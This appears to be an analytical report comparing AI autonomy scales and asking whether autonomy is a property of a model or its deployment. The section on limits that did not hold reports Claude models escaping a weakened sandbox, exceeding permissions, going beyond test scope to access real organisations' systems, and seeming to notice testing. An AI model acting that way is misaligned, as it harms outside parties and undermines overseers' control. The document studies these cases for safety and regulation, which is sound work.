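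At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This does not show that fewer interventions caused the improvement, because better models would explain both changes.

Some planned aviation services are incompatible with the pilots' position. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), air taxis may be among the first passenger aircraft to fly without a pilot on board who makes or supervises every decision. EASA says some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. If a system is demonstrably safer without a person's approval, requiring that approval leads to avoidable deaths.

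The pilots' argument about accountability would still apply, but it can also support moving responsibility to whoever has control. Respondents to EASA's survey leaned towards this. Berlenga reports that when a person and an AI-based system work as a team, 39% would hold the organisation that deploys the system accountable, and 6% its human end user.

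## How do other autonomy scales sort the same agents?

Other fields have their own scales of machine autonomy, which would sort the five deployments differently. Some of the differences are only in numbering. Others arise because the scales measure different things, such as how often an agent involves its user or how much it can affect.

### Levels for a driving feature

The best-known autonomy levels are for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines six. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the system steers, controls the speed or does both, while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving but may alert a person to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such person because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, but it works only under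 certain conditions, such as within one business district. Level 5 has no such limits.

SAE assigns a level to whichever driving feature is engaged. One car can offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 parking, whereas EASA's rule would give the whole system the highest of these levels. SAE's method would suit coding agents better in one respect, because each permission mode would have its own level. A bank whose programmers approve every command would then be in a different class from a company that runs the same product unattended.

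SAE International also wants people to state a feature's level together with the conditions the feature is designed for. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far better technology.

The manufacturer assigns an SAE level according to its design intent, because no set of tests could verify the level conclusively. Users' behavior doesn't change the level. If the person who should be ready to take over from a Level 3 car falls asleep, they still have that role and the car stays at Level 3. By the same reasoning, a programmer who has time to check only three in five of an agent's actions is still its supervisor. SAE can ignore the difference between people's assigned roles and their behavior because its levels impose no requirements. EASA's levels do, so a developer could avoid some of them by assuming that the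 supervisor is attentive.

### Levels for the user's role

*Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by Morris and colleagues (2023), proposed an early scale for modern AI that tied autonomy to technical progress. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, the scale's levels of autonomy correlate with the paper's levels of generality. At Level 2, for example, the AI is a "consultant" that acts only when a person calls on it, and at Level 3 it is an equal "collaborator".

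Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate autonomy from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. In their example, the user asks the same agent for the same report, on the economic impact of generative AI, at every level.

- **L1, operator:** the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises documents on request.
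- **L2, collaborator:** the two divide the work, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks.
- **L3, consultant:** the agent plans and does most of the work but asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over.
- **L4, approver:** the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
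- **L5, observer:** the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues propose using these levels in autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools, prompts and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. An independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would then run its own tests.

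The developer would have to renew the certificate when the tools or the environment changed. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can manipulate a database. A coding agent that writes its own tools could invalidate its certificate in the middle of a job.

The proposed test has a further problem because it measures how much help an agent needs, while the definition concerns how much involvement its developers designed in. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, and rate it L5 if it met a chosen standard on all of them. Otherwise they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeded. A capable agent that normally asks before every command would be rated L5 if the testers switched off the prompts, but would stall at the first prompt if they left them on. The outline of the test does not specify which they should do.

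Certificates could still improve AI companies' safety policies, some of which treat a model's ability to complete certain tasks alone as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues point out that an L5 agent might cross such a threshold by earning money unaided, while an L4 agent would not because it needs one click of approval. If any user would approve, the two agents are about equally risky. The example supports testing agents with a user present, but it also shows that agents at different levels can pose similar risks.

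### Measuring more than autonomy

Feng and colleagues' scale grades only autonomy, which they distinguish from agency, the capacity to act. Agency depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts that scale and adds a second one for agency. An agent at the lowest agency level can only reason about the text it receives. The next levels add harmless local tools, then read-only access to outside sources. The top two levels let the agent change outside records, first in ways that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and then in ways that are hard to undo, such as making a payment.

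Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy:** how far the system can act without outside direction, on a scale adapted from the driving levels.
- **Efficacy:** how much it can change its environment, and how much that environment matters.
- **Goal complexity:** from one simple goal to many subgoals that the agent has to balance and put in order.
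- **Generality:** from a single task to everything a human mind can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each agent a profile of scores rather than a single level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3 on autonomy, efficacy and generality, while a Waymo driverless car scores 4 on autonomy and efficacy but 2 on generality. A profile can change when a developer adds tools or deploys the same model elsewhere, so they suggest reassessing agents regularly.

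*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent from its scaffold's code, without running it. It grades five attributes as lower, middle or higher: the actions available, the environment, how freely agents interact, how often they consult a person, and how well people can monitor them. Several of these correspond to a line of code. In AutoGen, the framework the paper studies, for example, one setting determines whether an agent asks for human input always, never, or only about when to stop.

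Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications this way. Eight received the highest grade for actions, generally because they could run arbitrary code, and seven received the highest grade for working without consulting a person. The method needs few resources and avoids the risk of running a dangerous agent. But someone reading the code cannot tell whether a programmer is at the screen, which is the main difference between deployments (c) and (d).

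*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for use at ExxonMobil that separates what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability from C1 to C5, and this rating caps its allowed autonomy. Within that cap, they choose an autonomy level from A1 to A5 at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application.

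An A1 agent carries out a single task when called, and an A2 agent only advises. An A3 agent carries out several steps under supervision, and each action must be approved, reversible or protected in some other way. An A4 agent pursues a goal without approval for each step, even if some steps are irreversible. An A5 agent runs an operation within policies people set in advance.

### The five deployments side by side

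None of these researchers has classified the online shop's five deployments, so the entries below are interpretations of their definitions.

| Deployment | EASA | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (autonomy, efficacy) | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Chat assistant without tools | 1B | L1, operator | 2, 2 | A2 |
| (b) Agent that asks before every command | 2A | L1, operator (L2 is arguable) | 2, 3 | A3 |
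| (c) Agent that runs commands while the programmer watches | 2B | L2, collaborator | 2 (3 is arguable), 3 | A3 if its actions are reversible, otherwise A4 |
| (d) Agent that works overnight and sends alerts | 3A | L4, approver | 4, 3 | A4 |
| (e) Team of agents started by another program | 3B | L5, observer | 5, 3 | A5 |

The scales broadly agree on the order of the agents but disagree about where the large steps are. EASA separates (a) from (b) because the machine acts in (b). For Feng and colleagues, a user who has to approve each action is still an operator, so both agents can be L1. Their shared level could mislead a security officer, since only the agent in (b) can delete files. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile, the two agents differ in efficacy but not in autonomy.

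The efficacy scores are based on those Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 (2) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools (3). They are rough because the scheme includes only simulated, physical and "mediated" environments (where the AI affects the world through people), and an agent that changes a live website fits none of these well. Assuming (b) to (e) have similar tools, their efficacy stays the same while their autonomy rises from 2 to 5.

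Deployment (c) could be A3 or A4 because Zheng and colleagues build reversibility into their levels. They count a coding agent's commits to a version-controlled project as reversible. If the same agent could also permanently delete customer records without asking, it would belong at A4, even if the programmer watched it just as closely. Safin and Balta object to mixing reversibility with approval because, in their view, whether someone can undo an action depends on the action and the tool, not on who approved it.

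In deployment (e), the scales differ over who counts as a user. Feng and colleagues allow a user to be another AI. If one agent coordinates the others and they consult it constantly, each of the others could hold an L2 or L3 certificate, although no person is involved. EASA counts only people, so it puts the system at 3B however much the agents consult one another. Zheng and colleagues would probably not permit (e), because they rate advanced coding agents C4, which caps those agents at A4.

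Two other scales would rank the same agents in a different order. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reserves its top level for agents that can delegate authority to other agents, so a closely watched agent that starts sub-agents would rank above one that works alone all night. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky, on which an agent reaches Level 3 only if it can recognise that a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. The agents in that study sent emails and ran commands on their own but could not reliably recognise when to hand over, so they ranked at Level 2 of 5. The overnight agent might also be at Level 2 for the same reason.

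### Asking only at risky steps

Many agents fall between (b) and (c). They work freely but ask before doing anything risky. In the setting OpenAI recommends, for example, Codex asks before using the network.

Feng and colleagues put such an agent at L4, their second-highest level, because it rarely involves the user. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale its autonomy is 3, the level for systems that need a person's input on critical decisions. On EASA's scale it is at 2B if the programmer watches between requests, and at 3A if they do other work until a request appears, because the request then acts as an alert.

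Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval. The first agent is more autonomous if the measure is how often it asks, but constant prompts may leave a user with less real control than a single prompt before a payment.

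It also matters who decides when the agent asks for approval. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always pauses at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent judges whether to stop. A checkpoint before every payment keeps full authority over payments with the user, but under escalation the user has a say only if the agent recognises the payment as risky, which Feng and colleagues admit may be hard for agents to judge. Both designs fit L4. Under EASA's definition of authority they should count differently, because escalation lets the agent decide to pay without approval.

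### What EASA's scale has and what it lacks

EASA's scale ties its levels to specific duties, so moving from 1B to 2B adds numbered objectives that a developer can look up. The other scales are tied to looser guidance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend oversight that grows with autonomy, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which adopts the five user roles, calls for stricter controls at higher levels. Neither recommendation is a list of objectives like EASA's. EASA's scale also states how much authority the end user keeps, which helps show who could have prevented an accident.

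EASA's scale does not measure how much an agent's tools can affect. Two agents that run overnight may both be at 3A, even if one is confined to a copy of the code and the other can delete the company's backups. Safin and Balta's agency levels would separate them.

Reversibility is missing too. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1 for each task. The ratio depends on how the tools are configured, so engineers know it before the agent starts, which would suit a regulator who needs a fixed classification before approval.

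EASA's level also doesn't depend on the complexity of the goal or the length of a run. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from the length of the tasks an agent can complete, compared with the time people need. METR's time horizon could be used for this.

Some of these gaps matter less in aviation than they seem to, because if an irreversible action could cause an accident, the safety assessment should identify that risk and raise the assurance level. Anyone who uses the AI levels for ordinary software without that assessment loses this protection.

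### One ladder or several?

The main objection to any single autonomy scale is that it combines quantities that vary independently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) follows earlier work in treating autonomy as continuous and multidimensional. Even SAE International acknowledges that a driving system's role and its operating conditions are independent, and says its levels combine the two for simplicity.

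Safin and Balta give two examples. One agent scans new laws around the clock and posts summaries, but cannot change any record. Another updates official records, but only when an official triggers each step. A scale based on authority ranks the first far above the second, although a mistake by the second could do more harm. If a regulator demanded more evidence for the first agent based only on its level, much of the effort would be misdirected.

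The usual reply is that regulators need few classes. Zheng and colleagues chose five levels partly because lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, have to apply them, and people apply complicated schemes inconsistently or ignore them. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses three levels for medical agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, with six grades each, allow 1,296 profiles, too many for a regulator to write separate rules for each.

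There is some evidence that extra dimensions are hard to grade. Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, to measure how well their three raters agreed. Kappa was 0.65 for how often an agent consults a person but only 0.30 for the actions it can take. The second attribute is close to reach, which EASA's scale lacks. The sample was small, at ten applications, and raters with access to the developers might agree more. Still, a regulator who added a grade for reach would need clearer definitions than the ones these raters used.

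The reply justifies having few classes, but not having only one scale. Two scales, one with three grades of authority and the other with three grades of reach, would give nine classes. These would be enough to separate the agent that summarises laws from the one that updates official records, and EASA's own scheme already has more, with 24 combinations of AI level and aircraft assurance level.

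## Is autonomy a property of the model or of its deployment?

The online shop runs one model in five deployments, which range from Level 1B to Level 3B. This suggests that autonomy is a property of the deployment. But engineers also make meaningful claims that one model is more autonomous than another before anyone has deployed either. Much of the disagreement arises because "autonomy" has three meanings.

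### Authority, ability and adherence

The company that deploys the model grants the system **authority**, which is the set of decisions and actions it may take without approval. EASA's AI levels grade authority. **Ability** is the length and difficulty of the tasks the system can complete with the authority it has. **Adherence** is how reliably it stays within that authority.

| Meaning | Depends on | How to find out |
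|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permissions, and whether anyone supervises | Read the configuration and ask who is on duty |
| Ability | Mostly the model, partly the scaffold | Set tasks of increasing length |
| Adherence | The model's training and the situation | Offer chances to exceed the limits and count how often it does |

Authority belongs to the deployment, because the deployer can change it in a minute without touching the model's weights.

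Ability comes mostly from the model, but the scaffold can change it a good deal. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the job. The system will complete 37% of such jobs. If the scaffold tests each step and the model can then repair half its errors, the figure rises to 61%. A better model that got 99.9% of the steps right would complete 90% without tests. Real errors tend to come in clusters, so these numbers are only an illustration.

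Adherence is the hardest to attribute to either the model or its deployment. Training affects it, but so does the situation. For example, an agent may meet an obstacle it could go around, or find a password in a file that it could misuse. Any measured rate of adherence therefore describes a model in a particular setting.

EASA hardly needed a term for adherence, meaning staying within granted authority, for the systems it had in mind. Daedalean's landing-guidance network can only report where the runway is, so it can't exceed its authority, but a coding agent with a command line can.

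### The case for the deployment

The argument has four premises:

1. An AI level describes how a system and its end user divide authority.
2. A model on its own has no end user, no task and no permissions.
3. The same model can run in deployments that divide authority differently.
4. If the level changes while the model stays the same, the model alone does not determine the level.

The argument starts from EASA's 2026 conference paper, which distinguishes the levels by the relationship between the system and the human end user. Someone who uses "autonomy" to mean ability can reject this definition, but is then talking about a different property.

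The order of steps in EASA's process supports the claim that a model on its own has no level. As in the Boeing case, EASA has the applicant settle the end users, tasks, concept of operations and functions before classifying anything. The model enters only in the functional breakdown, when the applicant decides which parts will use machine learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) follows the same order in its collision avoidance example, deriving the conditions the model must handle from the whole system's concept of operations, operational domain and functions. The developer of a frontier model reverses this order by training the model before anyone knows what most of the systems built on it will be.

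EASA has already looked at a language model within a defined application. In August 2025, it listed on an event programme a joint investigation with the Lufthansa Group into a troubleshooting assistant built on a large language model. Unlike the underlying model, the assistant has a specific job and users.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are a real commercial example of one model in different configurations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a different Claude model answers the requests that Fable's safeguards block. A Fable customer is therefore using a system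 of several models and filters, which shows that a product can differ from the model it is named after. Fable and Mythos differ in which subjects they will handle, not in who approves their actions, so the difference doesn't affect their AI level.

The argument shows only that the model doesn't determine the level by itself. The model could still limit how high the level can be, just as a lorry's engine limits its speed whoever is driving.

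### The case for the model

A model's ability limits how much authority is worth granting it. A company gains nothing by leaving a weak model in charge of its servers overnight, so ability is a fair predictor of the levels at which people will deploy a model.

Evaluators can also measure a model's ability before any customer has chosen its permissions. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results.

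Another argument is that customers can widen a model's permissions after release. Many buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. They write the scaffold themselves, so a customer who approves every command at first can remove that step a week later. A regulator who looked only at the deployments planned at release would miss most of the ones that matter.

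Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, with any tools and no approvals, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot control any of this, so it can only take precautions before release, when the model may not have been deployed.

These are good reasons to examine models before release, but they don't make the AI level a property of the model. A model's ability only helps predict the level. The arguments about customers and open weights concern who can still prevent a bad deployment, and therefore where to place legal duties. Aviation has a similar problem with engines, whose makers don't control which aircraft will use them, so authorities approve the installation as well as the engine. Most companies that install a coding agent don't answer to any such authority, which makes the case for examining the model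 stronger outside aviation.

A better argument that autonomy is a property of the model concerns whether an agent adheres to the limits its deployer sets. EASA defines authority as an ability to make decisions without approval, and an agent that can get around an approval step has that ability whether or not anyone granted it. The argument that autonomy is a property of the deployment assumes that a system has exactly the authority its deployer grants.

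### Limits that did not hold

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If the scenarios were the same, the difference comes from the models, and a deployer who read only the configuration would not have seen it.

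The percentages don't apply to ordinary use. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that these were controlled tests and that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. So its behaviour in real work may be worse than its score suggests.

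The setting matters as much as the model. If a properly built sandbox stopped 99% of the attempts that succeeded in the weakened one, Mythos 5 would exceed its limits in about 0.4% of scenarios, far less often than Mythos 5.2 did in the weakened sandbox. A company could gain more by fixing its sandbox than by changing its model, though doing both would be best.

Figures from monitoring are much lower. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model exceeded its permissions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single responses from the model) it monitored. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. The chance of at least one such case still grows with the length of a run. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, with cases spread evenly, a run of 600 completions would have about a 6% chance of containing at least one.

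The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. The safeguards that normally accompany the general-release version, and that a customer's deployment would normally have had, were off.

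Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. In EASA's terms, the documented operational domain did not match the one the system was working in, and better adherence by the model would not have corrected that mismatch.

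Anthropic took some time to find all four. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that also had internet access. That set included an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic didn't identify until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe or worse. Such cases appear to be rare, but a company with full access to its own records can still overlook one for months.

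A deployer should count a limit towards a lower AI level only if something outside the model enforces it and the deployer has tested it with that model. If a company moved an agent from Mythos 5.2 back to Mythos 5, the agent's written permissions would stay the same, but the company would have weaker grounds for claiming Level 2. The level would still be a property of the deployment, but part of the evidence for it would come from the model.

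### Why every model comes out at 3B

Suppose a regulator nevertheless applied EASA's rule to a model sold through an API. The rule gives a system the highest level it reaches at its full capability. A customer could call the model from a program, connect its answers to tools and leave no person in the operation. That use would be Level 3B, so the rule would classify the model itself as 3B.

The same reasoning applies to every model on sale, even weak ones such as a five-year-old model that sorts emails and deletes the ones it labels as spam. If all models are at 3B, the level can't help a regulator decide which models need more scrutiny.

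EASA could reply that this misuses its rule, because "full capability" refers to a system with declared users and tasks, and an API has neither. The reply is correct, and it is another reason not to classify bare models. But the same difficulty arises with any product general enough to work both with and without supervision, such as Claude Code.

### Three possible repairs

One option is to classify each product rather than the model. This suits narrow products. An assistant that suggests repairs to a mechanic would be at level 1B, whatever else its language model could do. The approach works badly for general coding agents, whose makers sell supervised and unsupervised modes together. It also leaves unclear whether the developer or the customer should classify an agent that the customer builds in-house using API access, because no one has sold the finished product.

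A regulator could instead classify a model by the permissions its provider allows. If a provider's terms required a person to approve every consequential action, its model would be at Level 2. But the provider usually can't tell whether anyone did, because a request that a person approved looks the same as one that a program sent by itself. Providers can enforce limits on subject matter more easily, as Anthropic does with Fable, but an agent can still run unattended on a permitted subject. For open weights the provider enforces nothing, so every open model would return to 3B. Classifying by permissions is most useful where the provider also runs the scaffold and can lock the approval step.

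The remaining fix is to use two ratings. The model gets an autonomy ceiling, which is the highest AI level at which the evidence supports using it, and each deployment gets its own level under EASA's test. If a company planned a deployment above the ceiling, it would have to reduce the system's authority or supply its own evidence. Zheng and colleagues' framework for ExxonMobil already caps autonomy in a similar way.

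| Method | Coding agent with approvals locked on | Same agent, overnight with alerts | Open weights nobody has deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the model | 3B | 3B | 3B |
| Classify each product | 3B if the product also has an unattended mode | 3B if the product can run without an end user | No level yet |
| Classify by the provider's permissions | 2A only if the provider enforces approval | 3A if the provider requires someone on call, otherwise 3B | 3B |
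| Ceiling plus deployment level | 2A | 3A, if the ceiling allows it | A ceiling, no level yet |

Only the method with two ratings both reliably separates the supervised agent from the overnight one and provides information about an undeployed model. It also keeps ability and adherence out of the AI level, where they don't belong.

A ceiling would be hard to set, however. A model may be reliable enough to update documentation unattended but not to issue refunds. A single ceiling would be too strict for one task or too lax for the other, so evaluators would have to set one for each kind of task. The more kinds they distinguish, the closer they come to classifying deployments again. A ceiling is also only as reliable as the tests used to set it, and a model that picks up signs of testing may behave differently in service.

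A ceiling would also reverse EASA's order. In EASA's scheme, the developer first determines the level and then has to produce the evidence that level requires, whereas a ceiling would use evidence to set the highest level a deployer may choose. The ceiling is the result of an assessment, and calling it another AI level would confuse the two.

### Reusing a model that does almost everything

EASA already has rules for applicants who build on somebody else's model. Before reuse, RU-01 requires the applicant to compare the model's intended behaviour, operating conditions and performance with what the new application needs. This assessment also covers the technical documentation, licence restrictions and required assurance level. Under RU-02, the applicant analyses the model's functions to confirm that they fit the new design. RU-03 covers analysing and deactivating unused functions.

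Deactivation is straightforward when functions have separate parts. An engineer can disconnect the output of a vision network that detects vehicles and keep the one that detects runways. A large language model has no separate part for writing contracts or finding flaws in software. The same weights contribute to both, so switching off one ability can damage others.

Even the analysis that RU-03 requires is difficult, because the applicant needs a list of the model's unused functions. Nobody knows everything a frontier model can do, and users keep finding new abilities after release.

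There are several partial substitutes for deactivation:

- **Instructions:** the applicant tells the model to refuse everything outside its job. This is cheap, but a user or a hostile document may persuade the model to ignore the instruction.
- **Filters:** a separate classifier blocks unwanted requests or answers. Drawing the boundary is difficult. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.
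- **Further training:** the applicant trains the model not to perform the function. EASA would probably treat this as transfer learning, the adaptation of a trained model to a new task, to which all fifteen learning-management objectives apply.
- **Removing tools:** the model can still write a command to delete a database, but nothing will run it. This prevents the effect without removing the function.
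- **Restricting the output:** a maintenance assistant might be able to return only part numbers from an approved list. Its other abilities then have no way to reach the mechanic.

For agents, removing tools is the most convincing of these, because an engineer can verify that a tool is absent. But it helps little if the agent keeps a command line, because that one tool can do almost anything on the computer. Restricting the output comes closest to what RU-03 requires, but it gives up the generality that was probably the customer's reason for choosing a frontier model.

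Documentation is a further obstacle. EASA lets an applicant rely on the supplier's documents for several training objectives, including generalisation bounds (LM-04) and reproducible training (LM-07). If the documents are insufficient, the applicant must meet those objectives itself. Frontier developers generally keep their training data and methods private, and an outside company can't reproduce the training. EASA's rules also assume that the applicant has a copy of the model, either one that it converts for its own hardware or one that is ready to run. With an API, the model stays on the provider's computers.

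A low-criticality use would avoid some of this, because several of these objectives are probably discretionary at DAL D. That fits the strict criticality limits that the 2026 draft reportedly sets for off-the-shelf language models.

### Who should classify, and when

In aviation, one applicant is responsible for the whole system. With agents, responsibility may be split among the developer that trains the model, an integrator that builds it into a product, and the customer that sets permissions and decides who supervises. The developer knows the model best but can't see how the customer supervises it, and the customer may have no way to test whether the model follows instructions.

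A sensible division would have each party classify what it can observe. The developer, preferably with an outside evaluator, would publish the highest level the model can reach and the tests behind that finding. The integrator would assign a level to each mode it sells, assuming a stated kind of supervision. That level would apply to customers who kept to the mode and provided that supervision, while those who added tools or removed approvals or supervision would have to classify the resulting system themselves. Companies that build their own agents on an API or open weights would also do the integrator's work.

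Small firms may do the classification badly or not at all, and every party would have a commercial reason to prefer a low level. Preset modes would help firms that lack expertise. Where a mistake could do serious harm, somebody independent should check the classification, as EASA does when it discusses an applicant's proposal.

Dividing the work also creates a risk that everyone assumes somebody else has checked the limits. The four incidents with the unintended internet connection all occurred in evaluations that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. Whoever relies on a sandbox to justify a lower level should therefore test the sandbox, even if another company supplied it.

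EASA lists four changes that can affect a reused model, each of which requires revisiting different learning-assurance objectives. Moving an approved function to another airport means revisiting the work on data and testing. Giving the model a new function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft, means revisiting nearly everything. A new version of the training software mainly affects the training objectives, while new hardware mainly affects those on implementation. EASA's list covers evidence, not when to repeat the classification, but the same approach can be extended to deciding when to reclassify an agent.

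| Change to an agent | Classify again? | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or wider permissions | Yes | Adherence with the new permissions |
| Approval or supervision removed | Yes | Alerts and other oversight |
| New kind of task | Yes, if the person's role changes | Ability on the new task |
| New model version, same permissions | Only if its abilities change how people can supervise it | Ability and adherence |
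| Same model, running faster | Yes, if the supervisor may fall behind | Whether a person can still intervene |

Changes in speed are easy to overlook because new hardware doesn't affect EASA's training objectives. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. If the agent that acted every 18 seconds spent all of that time generating text, the full speedup would make it act about every seven seconds. A user who needs 30 seconds per check could then check at most 24% of its actions, down from 60%. The system could in practice move from Level 2 to 3A with the same model, task and permissions.

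A new model version usually does not change the division of authority, but it can change adherence substantially. Adherence improved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, but it may not improve with the next version. Customers who use a model through an API may not notice an update if the provider keeps the old name, so they need fixed versions and notice of changes. EASA already tells applicants who reuse a model to pay specific attention to its version and supporting documentation.

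## Could the level decide how much assurance a frontier model needs?

A proportionality rule bases the amount of assurance required on some feature of a system or its use. EASA's rule uses the AI level together with the assurance level, which reflects how bad a failure would be. A regulator of frontier models might prefer the AI level alone, because finding out who approves an agent's actions is easier than working out how much harm the agent could do.

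### What the rule has to do

The feature the rule uses has to rise with risk, or developers will spend their effort on the wrong systems. It has to be measurable before the system goes into use. Companies should not be able to lower it without lowering the risk. It should also stay the same when a product changes in ways that don't matter, so that developers don't have to redo their evidence every month.

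Once someone has chosen a deployment, the AI level is fairly easy to determine in advance, except for the part that depends on whether anyone will monitor the system. The level can't help decide how much assurance a model needs without a specific deployment, because every model then comes out at 3B.

The level is less stable because Anthropic's users switch to full automatic approval more often as they gain experience. A rule based on actual use would therefore raise the level for many of them even if the product never changed. Classifying each product at its full capability avoids this, but it puts nearly every general coding agent at the top level unless the customer locks the permissions.

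### Does a higher level mean more risk?

For a given task, it usually should. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error on a share *e* of its tasks, each error does damage *S*, and a person catches a share *c* of the errors before they take effect. The expected damage per task is

S × e × (1 − c)

A higher level lowers *c*, because the person sees less and can stop less. If *c* falls from 90% to zero, the expected damage rises tenfold.

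Damage varies far more than that between tasks. A meeting reminder sent to the wrong person might cost €10, while an error in a payment system might cost €10 million. If an agent that sends reminders and an agent that edits the payment system make errors equally often, and a person catches 90% of the payment agent's errors, its expected damage is still 100,000 times that of the unsupervised reminder agent.

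Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control a user cedes to an agent, the more risks arise. They examined how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They conclude that risk rises for nine of them, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and find both benefits and risks for the other five, such as efficiency. One reason they give is that errors cascade when an agent takes many steps. Another is that people set guardrails for what they can foresee, while the agent can keep creating processes outside those guardrails.

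Mitchell and colleagues' catalogue is based on reasoning and doesn't measure harm. For seven of the 14 values, they also find risks that come from the underlying model and exist at every level. Their top level differs from EASA's because it covers any agent that writes and runs new code. A coding agent that asks before every command seems to qualify for that level, although it is 2A under EASA's test.

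Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The episode supports human checks, but it is a poor argument for using the level to measure risk, because a warning system that only informs its users would be at Level 1 even though few systems have ever had higher stakes.

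Data from real agents show a similar mismatch. Anthropic had a Claude model score 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Few groups scored high on both. Routine system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

These figures don't show that more autonomy is harmless, because companies may keep people closely involved wherever mistakes are dangerous. Risky tasks would then have low autonomy scores even if autonomy makes each of them riskier. But a regulator who ranked today's agents by autonomy would still put many of the less risky ones at the top.

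#### Advice about weapons

A chat assistant that helps someone make a biological weapon is at Level 1, since the user makes every decision and does all the work. Anthropic still treats such help as one of the gravest risks its models pose. It has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Both thresholds depend on what the model can help with, regardless of who approves its actions.

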